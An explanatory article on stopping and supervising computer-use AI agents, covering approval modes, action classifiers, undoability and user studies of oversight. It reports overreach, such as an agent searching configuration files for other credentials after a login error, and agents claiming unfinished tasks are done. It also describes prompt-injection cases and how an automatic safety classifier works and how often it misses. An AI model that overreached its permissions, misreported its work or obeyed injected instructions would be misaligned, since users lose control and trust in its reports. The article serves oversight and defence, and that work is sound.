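# Stopping an AI agent during a task and reporting unexpected behaviour

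## What a computer-use agent does and where a person can step in

A computer-use agent combines an AI model with software that lets the model see a screen or a browser and act in it by clicking, typing and running commands. People use these agents for chores such as comparing prices, filling in forms, fetching receipts or booking a table. Google offers one called auto browse in its Chrome browser, Anthropic offers Claude Cowork, and OpenAI has one in ChatGPT that works in a browser on remote computers.

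A computer-use agent acts on its own wrong answers immediately, whereas a chatbot's usually stay text until somebody acts on them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, that in live software the same mistake can lead to a deleted file or an unintended transfer. So it matters whether a person can stop the agent partway through a task, which depends on how the agent works.

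### The loop

An agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model reads text and images and produces a reply. The harness is ordinary software that passes screenshots to the model, carries out the model's actions and enforces permissions. The model can act on the computer only through the harness. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool* (as of 1 December 2026), the developer's application receives each request from the model, translates it into a mouse or keyboard action, and returns the result. OpenAI's similar guide, *Computer use* (as of 4 June 2026), compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse.

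In a product that asks for consent, the two parts work together like this:

1. The user types a task, and the harness sends it to the model.
2. The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model.
3. The model replies with a request for one or more actions, for instance a left click at a given point on the screen.
4. The harness checks the request against its permissions and, where the action needs consent, asks the user.
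5. The harness carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it back.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model replies with ordinary text instead of a request for an action.

A turn is the whole stretch between the user's message and the moment the agent hands back control. It can contain dozens of clicks.

Step 4 is less secure than the list suggests. Anthropic's sample loop carries out every request from the model directly, so a developer who wants a person to confirm anything has to build that in. The model can also request several actions at once (click here, type this, take a screenshot) based on a single view of the screen. Because one such batch can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers to put any human confirmation before each action in it. The sample loop also stops after ten rounds unless the developer sets another limit, which guards against an agent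 running too long and running up costs.

Every click passes through the harness, so the harness can end a task by not carrying out the model's next request. This works whatever the model outputs, and the harness doesn't need to send it a stop message.

### Booking a table

Suppose a user asks auto browse to book a table for four at a restaurant on Friday at seven. Gemini, the model behind the feature, first shows a plan, and the user checks it and clicks a button to start, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* (as of 26 August 2026). The harness then opens the restaurant's website. The first screenshot shows a calendar, the model asks for a click on Friday, and the harness clicks. The next screenshot shows a list of times, and the model asks for a click on seven o'clock.

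The agent then reaches a form with fields for a name and a telephone number. OpenAI advises developers to treat contact details as sensitive data and to count typing them into a web form as transmitting them. By this guidance, the agent should ask before it types the number, unless the user's original request specifically permitted it. A user who waits until the "Reserve" button to step in may be too late to keep the number private.

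Google aims to have Gemini ask the user for confirmation before it clicks the booking button, as it should before submitting other web forms or scheduling events. If the restaurant requires a deposit, Gemini may ask the user to make the payment personally. Once the booking goes through, the last screenshot shows a confirmation page, the model writes a short summary, and the turn ends.

Even this small job can go wrong because of how the loop works. The model works from screenshots, and the screen can change between the screenshot and the click. If someone else takes the seven o'clock slot, or a pop-up appears under the pointer, a sensible click can land on the wrong thing. The agent's closing summary is also weak evidence that the task succeeded. Anthropic warns that its model Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and Google says Gemini can mistakenly report an unfinished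 task as done.

### Where a person can step in

The booking offers an opening before the start, when the user reviews the plan, and another before an action, when the harness asks for approval. During the turn, the user can break in without waiting for a question. Any such act is an interrupt, and it takes one of these forms:

- A **stop** is an order to end the current task, carried out by the harness.
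- A **pause** is a halt from which the agent is expected to resume the same task.
- In a **takeover**, the user operates the browser or screen while the agent waits.

Afterwards the user can still try to undo the result, in this case by cancelling the reservation, but whether that works now depends on the restaurant, not the agent.

Chen and colleagues sort the ways of supervising a running agent into five "oversight surfaces", places in a product where a person can inspect, stop or redirect the agent's actions. The booking examples in the table are illustrative.

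| Oversight surface | What it is for | In the restaurant booking |
|---|---|---|
| Plan preview | Shows the intended steps before any of them has consequences | The user sees that the agent has picked the wrong branch of the restaurant |
| Step confirmation | Puts a checkpoint before an action that is irreversible, ambiguous or out of the ordinary | The agent asks before it presses "Reserve" |
| Interrupt, pause or takeover | Lets a person correct the agent before events on the screen outrun the correction | The user halts the agent when it opens another restaurant's site |
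| Action explanation | Preserves the reason the system treated a step as appropriate | The agent reports that it chose half past seven because seven was full |
| Reversible-action preference | Steers the agent towards drafts, trial runs and deletions that go to a recycle bin | The agent fills in the form and leaves it unsent |

The first three give the user something to do, while the last two make the user's decision easier or a wrong decision less harmful. Explanations deserve some caution because they are also model output and can be wrong in the same way as the clicks they accompany. Chen and colleagues draw the list from existing research and designs but do not measure how much harm each surface prevents.

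Vendors also disagree about where the main checkpoint belongs. Google shows the user a plan before auto browse starts. OpenAI tells developers to let the agent continue while it can make safe progress, and to ask for confirmation immediately before the risky action. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent has done anything, but the user approves it before anyone has seen the pages involved. A question just before the action concerns a specific button and the details shown beside it, but by then the agent may have visited many sites.

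Chen and colleagues would match the level of oversight to the risk of the action. For low-risk browsing they accept a log and a check afterwards, while payments, deletions and outgoing messages generally call for a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. In a finished product, much of this depends on the approval mode, the setting that determines which actions need the user's consent before they run.

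### Where the agent runs

A stop is an order to the harness, so it matters which computer the harness is operating.

On the user's own desktop, the agent works with the same screen, mouse and keyboard as the user. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* (as of 23 October 2026) describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, controls apps on a Mac. The user approves each app for the session, and the harness hides the others. The user can press Esc to abort the current action and take back the screen. Anthropic warns in *Use Claude Cowork safely* (as of 27 October 2026) that computer use has no sandbox, meaning no isolated environment between Claude and whatever is on the screen. Clicking a link in an approved app can open an app the user never approved.

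An agent in the user's browser has less access to the computer but broad access to the web, because it acts through the user's logins. Google's auto browse can reach every site where the user is signed in. The user can end an ordinary auto browse task by pressing the stop button or closing its tab, but a restaurant's server, for example, will still have any form the agent already sent. An action in flight is one that has already been sent to a program or website when the stop arrives, and the harness cannot recall it.

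A cloud task runs on the vendor's computers and can keep running when the user's device is off, so shutting the laptop, a natural reflex when something looks wrong, does not work as a way to stop it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that when ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's service for longer tasks, uses its cloud browser, it can keep working after the user closes the app or turns off the computer. New Claude Cowork tasks on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Ultra plans have also run in the cloud since 6 October 2026, and users on those plans have no setting to change this.

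According to Anthropic, a Cowork session in the cloud reaches the user's folders and browser only through the Claude Desktop app, so it loses access to the user's computer when that app goes offline. The session can still use the web and any online accounts the user has connected, such as email, so taking the app offline does little to stop a task that is about to send a message.

Some products move between these arrangements in the middle of a task. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can browse in the user's Chrome or in a remote browser, and if the user switches the device off before the task is finished, Spark may carry on remotely. The stop button in Chrome's side panel ends only the browsing, though a user could easily believe it ends the task. Gemini then looks for another way to continue, such as the remote browser or a different tool, or it may abandon the task. To cancel the whole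 task, the user has to press the stop button in Spark's text box.

### Attack, mistake or overreach

An agent can do something the user never asked for because somebody attacked it, because it got something wrong, or because it went too far in trying to finish the task.

Prompt injection is an attack that uses instructions hidden in content the agent reads to make it serve someone other than the user. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to summarise some emails, and one of them tells it to disregard earlier instructions and transfer $1000 to an account. Anthropic says the attack requires both that the agent can read material from outside the sources the user trusts and that it can take actions that could harm the user. The booking agent meets both conditions because it reads web pages written by strangers and can type the user's details into them.

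OpenAI states that only the user's direct instructions count as permission and that on-screen text never does, however urgent it looks. This principle should protect the user, but the model receives both in the same stream of input and has to tell them apart. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content, even against the user's instructions.

An honest mistake is an error an agent makes without an attacker's involvement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for an agent that misjudges how far an action's effects extend, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. Google's list includes more everyday errors, such as clicking the wrong button or putting the wrong quantity in a shopping basket. The booking agent that reserves Saturday instead of Friday also makes an honest mistake.

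In the third case the agent understands the goal but goes beyond its permission to achieve it. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. In one incident from the company's internal log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking. A booking agent might find seven o'clock full and reserve tables at three other restaurants as a precaution. Anthropic notes that such behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. The company also lists a fourth cause, a misaligned model that pursues its own goal, but said at the time of writing that it did not see this in practice.

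Chen and colleagues accept that these categories are still difficult to tell apart in real use. They describe an agent told to download one invoice from a customer portal, where a malicious banner contains an instruction to export the full session history. The agent has broad permission to upload files, and no step requires the user's approval. If the agent has adopted the banner's instruction as its plan, the cause is injection. If the agent is still trying to get the invoice, but the loose permissions and missing approval step let an unsafe export through, they call the cause "environmental misbinding", which overlaps with honest mistakes but can also lie in the set-up around the model. If the banner did not clearly steer the agent, and the agent read the task too broadly and exported extra files, it overreached. In all three cases, files leave that should have stayed, so the user sees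 much the same thing.

The user does not have to identify the cause before acting. Anthropic's defence against all four causes it lists is to block the action. The cause matters afterwards, to whoever has to fix the problem. Vetting what the agent reads does not stop it from overreaching unprompted, and a tighter task description may not help if a web page has hijacked the agent.

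## Setting up a task so that it can be stopped safely

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. How much harm a late stop can still prevent therefore depends on choices the user makes before the task starts, beginning with what the agent can access.

### Accounts, folders and sites

Anthropic sorts Claude's tools into two groups. Read tools let Claude take in content, for example by opening an inbox or taking a screenshot. Write tools let it act, for example by deleting a file, running a command or clicking on the screen. The company's guidance for Cowork treats write tools differently because they can produce actions nobody wanted, and it recommends human oversight when the stakes are high. On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic by default also prevents members from waiving approval for connector tools that can write. (A connector links Claude to an online service such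 as email or a calendar.)

Read access still carries some risk, because an agent can encounter hostile instructions in what it reads. A user who only wants a summary of an inbox can block the tool that sends email, which makes it harder for the agent to follow a hidden instruction to forward messages.

Blocking one route to an account may not keep Claude out, since it often has several. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* (undated), Cowork tries a connector first, then a browser, and finally clicks through the screen. If someone blocks the email connector but stays signed in to webmail in the browser, Claude can still reach the mailbox. Cowork's network settings also don't cover web search or Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. It's safer to work out which accounts and files the task needs and then block every route to the others.

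Anthropic suggests using a dedicated working folder, backing up anything important, and being careful with financial documents and credentials. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* (undated) recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. The same precaution makes sense for Google's auto browse, which works through the user's existing logins.

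ChatGPT's cloud browser starts without any of those logins. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* (undated) explains that the user signs in through a secure form, and the model never sees the password. The login then remains available to later tasks until it expires or the user clears that site's data. If a user signs in once to compare electricity tariffs, an unrelated task the next month may still be able to open the account.

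On the desktop, Cowork asks permission before using each app, and users can add apps to a blocklist. Anthropic blocks some investment and cryptocurrency apps by default. If a clicked link opens an unapproved browser, Anthropic can at least keep Claude from seeing the browser's window.

### Which actions need consent

The next setting is the approval mode. Most of the vendors' help pages on it are undated, and Anthropic has already renamed its modes once, so the labels on a user's screen may differ from those below. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* (undated) describes "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals", which appear in the menus as Manual, Auto and Skip.

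| Product and setting | What it checks | What can go ahead without the user |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork, Manual | The user allows or denies each request | Connector tools the user has set to "Always allow" |
| Cowork, Auto | An automatic check reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as unsafe | Anything that passes the check, and most "Always allow" tools without any check |
| Cowork, Skip | No automatic check | Almost everything except permanent file deletion and tools set to "Always ask" |
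| ChatGPT cloud browser | The user or ChatGPT reviews each new website, unless the user allows all sites; ChatGPT asks again before consequential actions | Ordinary clicks and typing on an allowed site |
| Chrome auto browse | The user reviews the plan, then confirms sensitive steps | Steps that Gemini doesn't treat as sensitive |

Even in Manual mode, Claude can use an email tool without asking if the user once set it to "Always allow". In Auto mode, the same tool also bypasses the automatic check unless the connector marks it as destructive. It helps to review these old permissions before an important task.

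ChatGPT's "Auto approve" covers much less than Cowork's "Automatically approve". It lets ChatGPT review a website's address and interrupt the user only if the address seems unsafe. OpenAI has designed ChatGPT to ask separately before actions on the site that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment. "Always ask" is the default for websites. OpenAI advises against "Always allow", although even that setting keeps the confirmations for consequential actions.

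A user who approves a plan in auto browse also accepts that Gemini will choose the sites and may share personal information with them. Google aims to have Gemini ask again before it sends communications, changes the user's data or opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health information. Gemini may hand control to the user when the task requires accepting terms of service or creating an account. These safeguards depend on Gemini recognising such steps, and Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission.

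Some limits apply whatever mode the user picks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* (undated) prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting things in the browser. Anthropic elsewhere lists entering sensitive data as prohibited, but the guide lets Claude enter potentially sensitive information into a page if the user agrees, so a user shouldn't count on Claude refusing to enter it.

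The default mode matters because many people will never open the mode menu. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Auto would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise tasks still start in Manual, except in the Chrome side panel. The newest version of the Claude app offers only Auto and Manual.

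### How the automatic check works

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for draft replies to some emails, one of which hides an instruction to forward other messages to an attacker. A detector scans the email as it comes in and attaches a warning for Claude if it finds signs of an attack. If Claude tries to forward the messages anyway, a classifier compares that action with the original request. The classifier should block the forwarding because the user asked only for drafts.

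The classifier is an AI model that allows or blocks actions before the harness carries them out. Anthropic described the Claude Code version in March 2026. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. For other actions, a fast first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags gets a slower second pass, in which the model reasons before deciding.

The Claude Code classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't use them to lead the classifier to a bad decision, and leaves out the content because injected instructions arrive in it. When Claude uses a browser or the screen, the check also receives the latest screenshot. This should help it identify what a click would press, but may also expose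 it to text an attacker has put on the page.

If the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries a less risky approach or asks the user what to do. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

In the March tests, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of a small sample of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite the project's history. In a later company test, the check blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than human testers did, but Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes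 to live systems. All these figures come from coding work, so they are weak evidence about an agent that books travel or answers email.

Careful reading doesn't always reveal what an action will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a command that removes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because the instructions it runs are in a separate file. A web button marked "Continue" that places an order would pose much the same problem. To address this, they run each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and check the effects before keeping them. They block the copy's outbound network access because they can't reverse effects outside it, so the method can't be used to rehearse a payment on a live website.

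The user also has to judge whether the work is right, because a check for unsafe actions may well miss a harmless-looking mistake, such as a table booked for Saturday instead of Friday.

### What approval costs

Suppose an agent takes 60 actions to finish a task, and the user needs 5 seconds to approve each one. Approving every action takes 5 minutes. If only 4 of the actions send, buy or delete something, approving just those takes 20 seconds.

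The less demanding choice lets 56 actions through without the user's consent. These could include entering a telephone number in a form, overwriting a paragraph or changing who can open a shared document. The agent could also open a web address that contains private data, which sends that data to the site's owner even though the action looks like reading.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) provides some evidence on this trade-off. The researchers used recorded agent runs to work out where different approval rules would have paused the agent. They counted pauses in 1,209 ordinary runs. They counted the attacks the rules would have caught in 29 separate runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible.

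| Rule for asking the user | Pauses in ordinary runs | Attack actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Only before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before actions that write | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| A guard that also treats web reads as a possible leak | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The narrowest rule, which is closest to the 20-second choice, missed 20 of the 29. The guard caught all of them and added well under one pause per ordinary run. It would probably add more pauses per run for a computer-use agent, since the ordinary runs averaged only about seven actions. The attack sample is also small and selected, all the runs used one older model, and no real user answered any of the requests.

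A reasonable compromise is for the user to also approve first visits to new sites and any entry of personal details. If that adds 6 requests to the invented task, the user spends a total of 50 seconds on approvals. ChatGPT already asks about new sites by default, and Claude in Chrome should ask before entering sensitive information, whichever mode it is in.

In Cowork, a user can get close to this by choosing Auto and setting the tools that send or buy to "Always ask", an option Anthropic is introducing gradually. The user's answer then replaces the automatic check for that tool, so if the user clicks "Allow once" without checking the request, nothing else reviews the action. Choosing "Always allow" in a later prompt cancels the setting.

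Anthropic recommends full Manual mode when the task touches sensitive accounts, when the user is trying a tool or site for the first time, or when mistakes would be hard to undo.

### Scheduled tasks

An approval request only helps if someone is there to answer it. A cloud task can continue after the user leaves, and a scheduled task may start when nobody is around. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* (undated), scheduled tasks run in the cloud with the user's computer off and have the same connectors and plugins as ordinary tasks, except for linked accounts in its Personal Finance feature. Tasks that need local files or apps run on the user's computer instead.

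The manual set-up form asks for the task's instructions, approval mode and frequency, and optionally a folder. Users of the new Claude app can instead describe the task in a conversation and then review its name, schedule and instructions. Approval mode isn't on that list, so it's worth opening the finished task to check which mode is set.

If a scheduled task reaches a tool set to "Always ask", the task may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. Anthropic lets users avoid this by approving the tool for all future runs. This is convenient for a tool that reads a calendar, but if the tool sends email, the task can then send every later message without a person approving it first.

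Claude Code's scheduled cloud jobs, called routines, run without approval prompts, and the user can't choose an approval mode. A new routine includes all of the user's connectors by default, so the user has to remove the ones the task doesn't need.

Anthropic gives four precautions for scheduled tasks in Cowork:

- Begin with low-risk work, such as summaries, before automating anything more complex.
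- Keep sensitive files out of scheduled tasks, along with messages, purchases and other actions that are hard to undo.
- Check the results after each run.
- Pause or delete a schedule that's no longer in use.

Checking after each run is a lot of work when a task runs often. If an hourly task goes wrong just after the user's morning check, it can repeat the mistake about two dozen times before the next morning's check. A daily schedule is easier to supervise, and many summaries don't need to be updated more often than that.

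### Whether the result can be undone

The last thing to settle before the start is what the user could put right afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi divide agent actions into five classes, here with illustrative examples:

- **No effect:** the agent reads a page and changes nothing.
- **Restorable:** it edits a private file, and the user has the old version.
- **Compensable:** it makes a booking that the user can cancel for a known fee.
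- **Hard to recover:** it changes access to an account, and the user needs someone else's help to get back in.
- **Irreversible:** it sends private information to a stranger.

An action counts as restorable only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the user can put it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a backed-up file can meet these conditions, but sending an email can't once the recipient has read it.

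Anything needed to undo an action has to be saved before the agent acts. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on the same data, gives the example of a command that deletes a database along with the information needed to rebuild it. Tools in that design first save whatever they would need to undo an action. Payments and external emails can't be undone, so the software holds them until the agents ahead in the queue have finished. A user can do something similar by copying the working folder beforehand, asking the agent for drafts, and sending emails or making payments personally at the end.

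Even a good backup can cause harm if the user restores it carelessly. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the whole original file removed the agent's edit but also erased changes someone else had made since. Shared documents are therefore riskier to give an agent than private copies.

The pair also tested whether unsaved text can be recovered after a browser tab closes. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in their Chromium and Firefox set-ups but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich text editor, which allows formatting, was lost in all three. A user who wants to keep a half-written message should therefore end an auto browse task with the Stop button and leave the tab open.

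## How well people watch a running agent

A user who has limited the agent's access and backed up the important files still has to notice when something goes wrong. They may be able to spot the problem in an approval request, on the screen while the agent works, or in the result afterwards. Studies have found people missing serious problems at each of these points. But most of the studies are small, and several concern agents that write code rather than click through websites.

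### Approving one request after another

Anthropic describes approval fatigue as what happens when an agent asks for permission so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That doesn't prove they are careless, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would also approve. A test of whether users read the requests has to include planted ones that they should refuse.

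In the Anthropic test mentioned earlier, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat.

That drop is consistent with fatigue. In the invented 60-action task from the last section, the final ten requests would arrive after the user had already answered 50. But testers who had barely started stopped only 17% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some of them may not have understood what the commands would do, and fewer requests wouldn't fix that. Anthropic also used the test to argue for making Auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. People may do better with a question such as "Send this email to your landlord?", which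 is much easier to judge than a line of code.

People may also be better at reviewing plans than individual requests. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. A plan gives the user more to disagree with, and some rejections may only mean that the user preferred another method. Still, users who approved plans automatically would not reject 39% of them.

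### From approving to monitoring

People who use an agent a lot tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different levels of experience, all of whom signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

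Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise an agent as they gain experience. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Anthropic raises two other possible causes for these numbers. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input however closely they watched. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from users finding the setting they had wanted from the start.

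The mix of users probably matters too. Someone who signed up in late September 2025 would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study appeared in February. People who use the agent that heavily may have differed from casual users from the start. The interrupt rate is also measured per turn, so if experienced users give the agent longer jobs, each turn leaves more time to interrupt, and the rate can rise without anyone watching more closely.

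Anthropic charts approval and interruption rates separately, so it is unclear whether the people who approve less are the ones who interrupt more. A better test would follow the same people and check whether they interrupt more in sessions where they have switched approval off. The agent's performance can also affect how often people intervene. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

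People sometimes interrupt an agent without having caught a problem. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions of its own work by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Much of this is ordinary steering, and interrupt rates also leave out problems that nobody noticed.

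Interviews with developers make close monitoring look less likely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. These developers set limits before a task, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards, but they rarely monitored the agent in real time. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning, and the few who looked at logs or reasoning only skimmed them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers could manage without closer monitoring because they gave the agent small tasks, which it finished quickly.

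These accounts can be reconciled with the rising interrupt rate. The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, which often leaves little to monitor. Three of the developers said they spotted trouble from rough cues, such as an unusually long run, and the 17% of interrupts for slow or excessive work are consistent with that. Experienced users may be paying some attention to the agent without following its steps. That could be enough to notice that an agent is stuck, but they would probably miss a wrong date in a form.

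Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, and all of them used agents heavily, so they may not represent other developers, and even less so people who use agents for everyday tasks such as booking a table. Defaults have also changed since both studies. Many new Claude users now start in Auto mode and may never go through a period of approving every action.

### When the agent stops to ask

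An agent may stop to ask a question even when the user isn't watching. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that the difference grew as tasks became harder. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%) and to ask for missing credentials or access (12%). Only 11% of stops were requests for approval before an action. The rest gave the user a useful chance to steer but weren't safety checks.

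An agent's questions help most when its output reflects real doubt about the task. An agent that has confidently misread "Friday" as "Saturday" will probably book the wrong day without asking. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

People also appear to be less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic looked at actions that outside developers' software took using Claude, and found signs of human involvement in 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classification sometimes detected a person where there wasn't one.

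### Watching a live screen

People can lose track of what an agent is doing on a website even when they try to follow it. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants paid close attention to the web page and the chat panel while the agent worked, but seven lost track of whether it was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them. A user who believes the agent is waiting has no reason to press the stop button. Seven participants also missed quick actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and couldn't accurately recall what the agent had done. The confusion was worse for participants who had chosen to hide the agent's action descriptions or its activity on the page.

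In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how people supervise an agent on web pages designed to mislead. A dark pattern is a design that manipulates people into a choice, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Each of their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight others by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent. Participants could pause a recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent.

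Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published results show this in only 10. With supervision, people fell for it equally often in 4 tasks and more often in 2. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person shifts a result by roughly nine percentage points.

The comparison between people supervising an agent and people working alone also doesn't show how much the supervisors contributed, because Operator was already fairly good at these tasks. In an earlier phase without a supervisor, it avoided the dark pattern in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other 5. Supervisors avoided the pattern at least 91% of the time in the first 11, but they may have had little to do except let the recording play. The 5 tasks in which Operator stopped to ask are a better test of human judgement.

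| Dark pattern | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised or played down | 20% | 33% |

Supervision seems to have helped a lot with the first two. With the last three, at least half of the supervisors still fell for the pattern. When the agent asks a question, the user gets a chance to look, but the user can be fooled by the same page.

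Much of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms and conditions. They could avoid a dark pattern this way without recognising it. Participants in an experiment lose nothing by ending a task early, but a real user would still need the thing they were trying to buy.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Participants said they had not noticed a dark pattern 66% of the time when supervising and 59% of the time when working alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had selected. One participant accepted the agent's choice, then revisited the site and realised that the product might be the wrong size.

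The display made supervision tiring. It showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another, and eight participants described switching back and forth between them, often missing actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product but couldn't tell. These accounts come from interviews, which show what people found difficult but don't measure mental effort.

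When the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action first. They faced far fewer requests than Anthropic's testers did, and the requests concerned everyday decisions. Either difference could explain why they paid more attention.

### What a clearer display changes

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better account of the agent's work helps people find its mistakes. They used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent whose display includes a plan, a description of each action, summaries, screenshots and a live view of the browser. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm.

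In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got to the right answer. Another participant asked the agent to add a pizza and some extras to a shopping cart. The log listed three items but the cart contained two, and the participant believed the log.

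For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. Participants saw a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how often they recognised wrong answers as wrong, and their average time across all tasks.

| Display | What it emphasised | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
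| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | What the answer had to satisfy, and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own set of tasks, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent visited sensible pages in a sensible order, but it can hide the step where the agent misread a page.

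The final study added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record of the agent's work and compared this new display with the original. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each version, two right and two wrong. They gave 37 correct verdicts out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the original. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct verdicts came from accepting more of the right answers.

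It did change how long people took and how sure they felt. When they found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. When they missed one, they rated their confidence higher, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance. The evidence for the rise in misplaced confidence is a little stronger, although the margin of error around that rise almost includes zero.

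The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to participants missing errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a tick. A commercial product could easily have the same weakness if the same model does the work and checks it. The researchers also let participants use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Users at home might check less thoroughly and miss more.

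### Errors that look like success

An error is much easier to catch when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes passed them despite a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

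In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues found that some people didn't realise they had stopped checking until something went obviously wrong. One had been accepting an AI system's output until it cited an article that didn't exist. Many mistakes by a computer-use agent would be less obvious. For example, a restaurant's confirmation page looks much the same whether the booking is for Friday or Saturday.

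Past experience might make people more alert, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a type of failure rated it as more noticeable than people who considered it plausible but had never experienced it. Perhaps experience teaches users what to look for. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so those who reported a failure would naturally rate it as noticeable.

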